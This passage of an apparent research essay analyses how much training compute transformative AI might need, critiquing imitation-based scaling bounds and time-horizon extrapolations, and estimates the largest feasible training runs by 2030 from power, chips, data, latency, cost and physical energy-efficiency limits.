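Barnett and Besiroglu based their ranges for both inputs on estimates by Epoch staff. The middle 70% ran from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the length of text and from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown. With the original constants, these inputs give a median of about 10^35 FLOP, with 70% of the probability between 10^28 and 10^42. Some of the remaining probability falls below 10^25 FLOP, a scale developers had already reached in 2023 without producing transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu shifted some probability away from small runs.

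In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett called 10^40 FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound and put his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms. But the paper's inputs imply about a 24% chance that matching human text takes more than 10^40 FLOP, or about 10% with the corrected constants, so they don't support a bound that firm. Neither percentage accounts for uncertainty about the formula itself.

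His confidence makes more sense as a view about the true requirement, which should be lower than the compute needed for imitation. In 2023 he centred his own distribution on about 10^32 FLOP with that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 10^35 FLOP has an 84% chance of being enough and 10^36 has a 91% chance. These are close to Kokotajlo's 90% for 10^35 FLOP, though Kokotajlo's estimate was for 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment in its interactive model by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 by 5/7, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32. The 5/7 is a judgement call, and the scaling law provides no support for it.

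### Why imitation should be harder than the job

To pass as human, a model has to reproduce everything about human writing that a judge might notice, including habits and mistakes that are irrelevant to doing the job well. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can excel at the board game Go and still play in a way no human would. A model could likewise do useful research but write in a style that a judge would immediately recognize as not human.

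The difference seems large, judging by current models. Under the original formula, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4, would produce text that fools an expert for only about 1,100 tokens. Better algorithms since 2022 have probably extended this somewhat, but models already complete programming projects that take people many hours.

### Where the bound could fail

The slowdown factor lowers the bound for a questionable reason. Assuming a judge who is ten times less perceptive reduces the required compute by a factor of 3 million, but it doesn't make the model any better at science. In the example of one paper, an ideal judge would identify the model after about 105 tokens. The expert who reads to the end has missed most of the available evidence, which could include a subtle flaw in the argument. Only the last row of the table, which assumes an ideal judge, avoids this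 problem, and it has the highest figures.

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) also questions whether the slowdown is constant, since judges who knew they were too cautious could speed up, and people sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from the one the evidence supports. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowdown with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for both speed and accuracy. Until someone measures the slowdown factor, its middle range alone leaves the compute estimate uncertain by more than nine orders of magnitude.

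The review also raises the problem that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake. Such mistakes barely raise the training loss. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a blunder at each token, its loss rises by only about 0.001, but it would make five or six blunders in a 5,600-token paper. The loss also measures how well the model continues human text, not its own text after a mistake, so errors could build up over a long task. Reinforcement learning may help, because the model practises on its own output.

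Extrapolation is a further weakness. DeepMind's fit used models of up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so no run can have exceeded about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. One paper's example is six to nine orders of magnitude beyond that. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's. When they extended the curves to only 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Some of this difference came from poor optimization by the standard method, but in an artificial data set, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

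Changing the formula can improve predictions at shorter range. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that reduced the error of distant predictions about sixfold on one sparse set of runs, but only slightly when more runs were available. This makes the original formula an even less reliable basis for figures like 10^35.

The floor E is especially uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it with a standard error of 0.03, almost twice the gap of 0.0167 in the example. E may also include surprise that a better model could avoid. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used language models to measure how predictable English becomes with more preceding text. For ordinary web pages, predictions kept improving out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. A model with a short context window might therefore reach its own floor while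 a judge who remembers the whole document could still recognize its writing as a model's. Barnett accepts that a limited context window could have this effect. No amount of compute would then be enough for that design, though developers have since lengthened context windows greatly.

Some theory supports expecting the improvement to continue. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how quickly loss falls with more data from two properties of the text: how fast the correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable with context. If correlations fade as distance to the power −b, and the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as context length to the power −g, then the avoidable loss falls as data to the power −g/(2b). This gives an exponent of 0.141 for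 Wikipedia articles and 0.185 for simple stories, and both matched actual training results. More data helped mainly by letting the model use words further back. However, the tests covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and correlations in the Wikipedia text fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change at context lengths well short of a scientific paper.

The example also assumes that enough suitable text exists. It needs 4 × 10^16 tokens with the original constants, about 2,600 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, or 6 × 10^14 with the corrected ones, about 40 times as many. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* predicts that scarce data will be a greater problem for particular tasks than for AI in general. Science may be one of those tasks, and DeepMind fitted its formula to general text, not scientific papers.

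Papers also leave out most of the work behind them, such as failed experiments and decisions about what to try next. Barnett answers that a model that reliably writes high-quality papers must be carrying out the necessary steps somehow. That argument works for mathematics, where the proof is on the page, but it is much weaker for experimental science, because an expert reading a paper usually can't tell real measurements from plausible inventions. One reader also objected that important papers go beyond everything written before them, so a model could match the statistics of existing papers and still only restate what people already know. These objections undermine the inference from imitation to competence, and more compute doesn't fix that.

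### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

The loss formula describes training on text. Developers now follow this with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward a model for resembling people. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits its results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

R is performance, R₀ is its starting value, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and b sets the steepness of the curve. Performance approaches a ceiling, R_max, as C grows. A method that improves faster at first may have a lower ceiling than a slower one. If the ceiling is below the ability a task requires, more compute with the same method will never be enough.

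Such curves don't predict performance very far beyond the compute range they were fitted to. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that past results fit very well with both the S-curve and a simpler formula, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. But their predictions were highly reliable only up to twice the compute in mathematics, and varied more in coding and planning. In two game environments, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) accurately predicted the performance of runs up to 100 times larger. Neither result could support a separate bound at 10^30 FLOP or more.

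Reinforcement learning makes the bound from imitation more likely to hold, because it gives a model useful abilities without requiring it to match human text more closely. Compute used at answer time has a similar effect. The bound covers only training compute, and a model that can reason for longer, check its work or try again may succeed with less training.

### From training compute to task length

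Another way to connect compute with useful work is to measure the tasks that models complete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, plots METR's results against Epoch AI's compute estimates. Task length rose as compute to the power 0.694, or about fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute. The post extends this trend to 100-year tasks at about 10^35 FLOP and 5,000-year tasks at about 10^37 FLOP, and treats these as thresholds for weak and strong superintelligence.

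The post's arithmetic is correct. The line reaches 2.5 months at 10^31 FLOP. 100 years is 480 times as long and takes another 3.9 orders of magnitude of compute, so the line reaches it at 7 × 10^34 FLOP. It reaches 5,000 years at 2 × 10^37 FLOP. The post's claim about hardware is less sound. It gives 10^31 FLOP as roughly the most that 500,000 Nvidia GB300 units could do in a year, but each unit would have to perform about 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, as much as 700 H100s. The figure is probably based on the speed of a whole rack of chips. At the speed of an H100, 500,000 chips would do about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and newer chips would do a few times more.

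A bigger problem is that the models on the graph also differ in their algorithms, as the author acknowledges. The line therefore assumes that algorithms will keep improving as compute grows, so it doesn't show what more compute would do with any one year's methods. With only the four GPT models, the exponent falls to 0.509. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) came closer to isolating compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It found an exponent of 0.454, which means that with ten times as much compute, models can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

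These differences become enormous over a long extrapolation. The table changes only the slope of the forum post's line, keeping its value at GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP fixed. The first task length is the post's 2.5 months, taken as round-the-clock time, which is about as many hours as one person works in a year.

| Evidence for the slope | Exponent | One working year (FLOP) | 100 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
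| All models in the forum post | 0.694 | 10^31 | 7 × 10^34 |
| GPT models only | 0.509 | 10^33 | 2 × 10^38 |
| Llama and Qwen families, fixed algorithms | 0.454 | 10^34 | 8 × 10^39 |

The post concluded that superintelligence is a very long way off without a breakthrough in hardware or software. But AI could transform the world long before it could complete a 100-year task, and the line has already proved too pessimistic. METR reported in November 2026 that public models can do 27-hour tasks. The line requires at least 2 × 10^28 FLOP for tasks of that length, more than 40 times the compute of the largest training run with a published estimate. A commenter had warned in 2025 that trends from before large-scale reinforcement learning would be little help in predicting what came after.

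Whitfill and colleagues' results also help test the bound from imitation. With fixed algorithms, completing tasks ten times longer takes about 160 times more compute, whereas producing convincing text ten times longer takes 3 million times more. If task length is the better measure of usefulness, the imitation method greatly overestimates how fast the compute requirement grows, which is a safe error for an upper bound. The evidence covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the task lengths from other benchmarks. Their curve also flattens somewhat for the largest models. They suspect this is partly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. Adjusting for that improved the fit but did not remove all of the flattening.

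## How large a training run could be by about 2030

A 2024 study by Epoch AI estimates that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030. It covers four limits: electric power, chip production, training data, and latency (the minimum time each training step takes). For each limit, the study estimates how much one developer could get by 2030 and converts that into FLOP. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

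| Limit | What one run could get by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays of 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

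Power binds first, followed by chips. Data is the most uncertain limit, and latency is a distant one.

### Electric power

Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a 5 GW site for 2030. An H100 chip uses 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, bringing the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. A 5 GW site could run 2.9 million H100s. Epoch AI expected chips to become about four times as energy-efficient by 2030, so the same power would run the equivalent of 11.8 million H100s.

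An H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed at the precision Meta used for Llama 3.1. If the chips run at 40% of top speed for 300 days, or 2.6 × 10^7 seconds, the total is

1.18 × 10^7 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

A run of 100 days on the same site would reach about 8 × 10^28.

Five gigawatts is a lot of power for one customer. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 needed 27 megawatts, and a large aluminium smelter uses about 1 GW. Northern Virginia, the largest data centre hub in the United States, had about 5 GW across nearly 300 data centres in 2024. Epoch expected the region to reach about 10 GW by 2030 and thought a single local grid was unlikely to give one training run more than that.

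A developer could get more power by spreading a run over several sites. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and at 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW by 2030. Other computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one run, that run would get 8 GW.

Sites that train a model together have to combine their results after every batch, the group of examples the model processes between updates to its parameters. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km fibre loop linking the main US hubs, and combining the results takes two trips. A 300-day run could therefore fit in about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, this delay would allow a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Cable capacity is a tighter limit, but Epoch thought that developers could install enough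 for runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

New power stations would be affordable. In 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, and enough gas plant capacity to power it would have cost $1,500 to $4,000. Chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient, so Epoch expected power to add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Connecting the power is harder, because US transmission lines typically take ten years to complete and new plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. The US added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, so fast expansion has a precedent, but the estimate conservatively assumes no more growth than utilities and analysts were forecasting.

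### Chips

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity to make the processors. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of its production for that generation of chips. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected capacity for both to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

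The researchers then divided the world's stock of chips among competing companies and set some aside for serving customers. In the median case, this left the equivalent of 100 million H100s for one run. At 40% of top speed, these chips would perform 9 × 10^29 FLOP in a little over four months. If TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI chips, the limit would rise about tenfold.

### Training data

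The data limit follows from the rule that training compute is 6 × N × D. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla suggests using about 20 tokens for each parameter, so N is D/20 and the largest efficient run is

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D².

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which is enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The compute that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size, so doubling the data allows a run four times as large.

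Images and video could supply the extra data. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, they add more than 400 trillion tokens. But Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible, which is a major reason the range for data is so wide. It is also unclear how much pictures help a model reason. Sparse models use fewer parameters for each token, so they might run out of data at a scale at least ten times smaller.

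The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models. Epoch calculated that generating a synthetic training set might take about as much compute as training on it. In that case, a shortage of text would double the compute needed for a run, which is a much smaller problem than having no data. Epoch also warned that models trained too heavily on synthetic data might stop improving or get worse.

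### Latency and the movement of data

Some parts of training can't happen at the same time. A batch passes through the model's layers in order, and the next batch has to wait until the program has adjusted the parameters. However many chips a developer buys, the run lasts at least

delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches.

Each delay lasts only microseconds, but training a model with hundreds of layers on hundreds of millions of batches would take months for these delays alone. Starting a multiplication on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and combining results within a server of eight chips takes about 9 more. Each layer needs eight such steps, which take about 110 microseconds in total. Communication between servers can raise this to 400 microseconds.

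Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derived a formula for the largest dense model that developers could train in a given time:

largest run ≈ 0.019 × (b × T / (L × t))² FLOP.

Here b is the number of tokens in a batch, T the length of the run, L the number of blocks of layers, and t the delay for one multiplication. With batches of 4 million tokens, a three-month run, 100 blocks and a delay of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The 2024 estimate is similar. It assumes larger batches and a longer run, but also deeper models and longer delays.

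Long before that point, chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it has to use each number many times to stay busy. Multiplying two square tables with n numbers on a side takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, so n has to be at least about 900. If a developer divides the same model among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and spends more of its time waiting. Moving data between chips causes similar delays.

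Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and found that this problem becomes serious at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for sparse ones. In larger runs, each chip works at less than 80% of the rate it can sustain alone. Most of the gap between these thresholds and the estimate of 2 × 10^29 comes from the length of the run. In their simplified formula, the threshold rises with the square of the time available, because a longer run can train a larger model, which can use more chips efficiently. Extending the run from three months to 300 days raises the threshold for dense models from 2 × 10^28 to about 2 × 10^29.

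The threshold is also gradual. If utilisation falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, a run ten times larger needs about 20 to 30 times as many chips, which is wasteful but possible. Once latency becomes the limit, however, extra chips don't help at all.

The most important unknown is the batch size. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size the extra examples barely improve the correction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with the cube root, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek measured on its own models, the threshold rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though they considered that rather optimistic. Better hardware would help less. Cutting all delays to a tenth and connecting every chip with Nvidia's fastest links would raise the threshold to 5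 × 10^31 FLOP, but either change alone would leave it below 10^30.

### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer could get around many of these limits by training for several years, but it would probably lose to a rival that started later with better chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date and would last L years. Starting slightly later, by d years, loses a fraction d/L of the computing time. If chips improve at a continuous rate g, the delay also makes each remaining hour more productive by a fraction g × d. The gain and the loss are equal when

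L = 1/g.

If chips improve at 28% a year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Developers usually have to choose their training method at the start, so including algorithmic improvement of 54% a year shortens this to 1.2 years. Growing budgets are another reason to start later, and including them shortens it to 6.5 months. But developers can add new chips during a run, which removes part of the reason to wait for a bigger budget. In a May 2026 calculation that allows for this, the best length is 10.2 months.

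Using newer growth rates for chips and algorithms, Epoch AI puts the limit on run length at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier runs were getting 40% longer each year and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027. For the 5 GW site, stopping after 8.6 months reduces the total from 2.4 × 10^29 to 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP, and stopping after 6.1 months reduces it to 1.5 × 10^29. The limit therefore has little effect on the estimate for 2030, but developers can't use longer runs to make up for a serious shortage of power or chips.

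### What such a run would cost

Epoch AI (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $29 billion per gigawatt, including its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said it can reach $50 billion, according to The Information. The table applies both figures to sites with the efficiency expected for 2030. The last column shows the cost of renting H100s at the September 2024 price of $3.50 an hour. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used that price to show that 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

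| Training run (FLOP) | Site needed for a 300-day run | Cost of building the site | Cost of renting H100s at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 0.2 GW | $6 to $10 billion | $12 billion |
| 10^29 | 2 GW | $60 to $100 billion | $120 billion |
| 2.4 × 10^29 | 5 GW | $145 to $250 billion | $300 billion |

A site can serve other purposes after the run, so the construction cost overstates the price of one model. Rental costs should also fall a long way by 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while the 2024 study assumed about 31%. But a developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need a site three times as large.

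A run of 10^28 FLOP is well within the budgets of the leading developers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Building a site for a 10^29 FLOP run would cost more than either company spends on compute in a year.

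The companies that build data centres have more money. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025 and were on course to spend $600 to $700 billion in 2026. Stargate, now a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had planned about 7 GW of capacity at a cost of over $400 billion. Announced investment is therefore large enough for a run of 10^29 FLOP and probably for one of 2 × 10^29. But it pays for many sites with many users, and nobody has announced a single run of that size.

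It is less clear how long spending can keep growing. In June 2026, the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, introducing a panel of cloud executives, described capital as the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since the developers with the fastest-growing revenue can raise money much more easily than the smaller companies that build for them.

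### Power and chips since 2024

Construction has matched or outpaced the 2024 estimate. In November 2026, the largest AI site was Amazon's New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses. It had 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which already reaches the low end of the range for 2030. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts for computing equipment in 2028, or about 2,700 megawatts with cooling and other overhead.

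The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would exceed 3.5 GW by the spring of 2028, so the known plans fall short of the trend. But the list includes only sites where construction has started, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so one started in 2027 could still be ready before 2030. An earlier Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found that their power needs doubled every year, which would put the largest at 9 GW in 2030.

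Developers also plan to avoid the slow grid by generating their own power. In 2024, Epoch doubted that any existing or planned US power station could support a site of more than 3 GW by 2030, and expected larger sites to depend on the grid. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposals are now for campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power. Some of these will probably never be built, so the proposals are weaker evidence than construction would be.

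Computing capacity has grown even faster than power. The most powerful known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of its top speed with 8-bit numbers, it could perform 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Its computing equipment uses around 630 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with almost 1,400 for the H100 servers in the 2024 study. Efficiency has slightly more than doubled, which is faster than the study assumed, although Epoch's power figures for individual sites can easily be off by 40%.

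Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. In 300 days, it could perform about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need a site with 2.6 times that capacity. The record for computing capacity has recently doubled every seven months. Even if doubling slowed to every 18 months after Hyperion, a large enough site would exist by early 2030, with time to finish a 300-day run that year.

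So far, developers have had little need to spread a training run across the country. In late 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later would use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents if the trend continued. At least one site planned for November 2027 would have more than that.

Chip production is within the expected range too. Together, the forecasts for the number of chips and their speed imply that the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At the start of 2024, the world had the equivalent of 1.5 to 3.5 million H100s in total.

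Power still looks like the tighter of the two limits. The world had the equivalent of roughly 12 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year for four more years, it would reach around 550 million, and running that many at Hyperion's efficiency would take well over 200 GW. The Information cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW for all data centres in 2030. Chips will become more efficient before then, but unless they improve much faster than they have so far, power or money would probably slow growth in the number of chips before manufacturing capacity did.

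Training runs have not yet been large enough to really test the limits set by data and latency. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run the size of Grok 4 needs about 40 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text on the web. Such a run is also about a fortieth of the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect delays in moving data to start leaving chips idle.

### Where the compute went instead

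The weakest assumption in the 2024 study is that one run could use about a quarter of the AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's supply for all its work combined. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

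OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At 40% of top speed, it could have done all of Grok 4's training in about four days. Developers have therefore had enough chips for much larger runs and have used them for other things.

As a result, frontier runs appear to have fallen behind the trend, although an unpublished run may have closed the gap. The 2024 study extrapolated from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 at 4.1-fold growth a year, which gives about 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Grok 4 was well above the trend when it came out in July 2025, but its 5 × 10^26 FLOP is now only about half the trend value.

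Disappointing results are one reason for the pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the reception of GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model released in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-5. Continuing it would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

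Developers have since put more effort into reinforcement learning. This eases the data limit, because the model produces its own practice attempts. But it may make time a tighter limit, because a program can't score a long attempt until the model has finished it. The change does not explain why total training compute has stayed so low, since Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. Better algorithms and demand for compute elsewhere are more likely explanations.

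Much of that demand comes from customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up and that paying users were running into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer can't use chips to serve these customers while they are reserved for a large training run. In 2024, Epoch expected the leading company to devote about 80% of its compute to training, because it assumed that each year's training budget would be four times the last. That share has turned out to be far too high for OpenAI.

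None of this rules out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, but the compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would occupy the equivalent of almost 10 million H100s for 300 days, more than five times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. That fleet quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. After two more years at that rate, the run would take about a third of it. To justify the run, OpenAI would have to expect more from one very large model than from using the same chips for experiments and paying customers.

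## Physical limits on training compute

Money, chip factories and grid connections limit the training runs of the next few years, but a rich and patient developer could overcome all three. The laws of physics would still limit the size of a run. Speed isn't the main problem. According to Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, quantum mechanics allows a kilogram of matter to change state about 10^50 times a second, so it could in principle go through 10^45 steps in a few microseconds. Energy is a much tighter limit, because today's computers turn some of it into heat with every operation. The most compute a run could use is

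training compute = energy (joules) × efficiency (FLOP per joule),

so the limit depends on how much power a developer can get and how efficient chips can become.

### Efficiency today

An H100 chip can perform up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). This counts only the power the chip uses, not the rest of the data centre's. Nvidia gives figures for a complete 100-megawatt site built from its newest system, Vera Rubin. Dividing the site's top speed by its power gives 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, 7 × 10^12 with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^13 with 4-bit numbers. A site full of H100s, at 1,700 watts per chip, performs about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 8-bit numbers, so the Vera Rubin site is about six times as efficient at that precision.

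A Vera Rubin site using 8-bit numbers and running at the usual 40% of peak speed performs about 3 × 10^12 useful FLOP per joule, a reasonable estimate of current efficiency.

Lower precision accounts for part of the recent gain. Long multiplication multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so halving the number of digits cuts the work to about a quarter. Developers can't keep halving the digits for long, because 4-bit numbers already have only 16 possible values.

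### The limit for ordinary silicon

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which represents a 1 or a 0 as electric charge and loses most of the stored energy as heat at each switch. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could ever become. They counted the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

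energy per FLOP = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N, transistors switched per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at once; control circuits can add a factor of ten |
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, for reliability |
| C, capacitance of the wire (charge per volt) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre | Today's value and a tenth of it |
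| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Chips now use about 0.7 |

With the middle values, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP, which gives 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues got a lower typical value, 4.7 × 10^15, when they drew random combinations from the ranges, because the larger of the two energies mostly determines the sum. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

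These figures are for 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the estimate is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100. At the recent improvement rate of 40% a year, chips would reach that limit about 16 years after the H100.

Better chips can't deliver the whole gain unless networks, memory and cooling improve too. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI chips use about 40% of a data centre's power. If those chips used no energy and nothing else changed, the site would still draw about 60% of its present power.

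Moving a number can take far more energy than calculating with it. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), while fetching a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations. Their limit mainly reflects the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, so it understates the energy needed to move data.

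*Brain Efficiency*, a forum essay, argues that physics also sets a minimum energy for wires, because a signal must use at least the Landauer limit for every stretch of wire about as long as an electron's wavelength. If that length is a nanometre, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per nanometre. The middle values for C and V give slightly more, 4 × 10^-21, so if the essay is right, the central estimate is still possible but the more optimistic part of the range is not. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the essay's thermodynamics. Some doubt seems justified, because the Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and moving a bit along a wire doesn't have to erase it. Wires waste a lot of energy in practice, but this seems to be due to current engineering rather than a physical limit.

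### How many erasures a FLOP takes

The Landauer limit applies whatever a computer is made of. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates it as 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit at room temperature, about 300 kelvin. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Converting this to FLOP requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases.

The lowest estimates compare the number of bits entering an operation with the number leaving it. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result discards about 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 bits to allow for intermediate results. Tkachenko's *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) uses 16 bits as a benchmark for 16-bit arithmetic.

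Real circuits erase much more, because they work in many small steps and discard information at almost every one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out the inputs from it. The 4-bit multiplier in the silicon estimate contains 16 AND gates and 12 adders, which are also made of gates.

The circuit also has to be reliable. The chance that thermal noise pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit, E is kT ln 2 and the chance is one half, so the stored bit is random. A barrier of 40 kT, or 58 times the Landauer limit, reduces the chance to about 4 × 10^−18.

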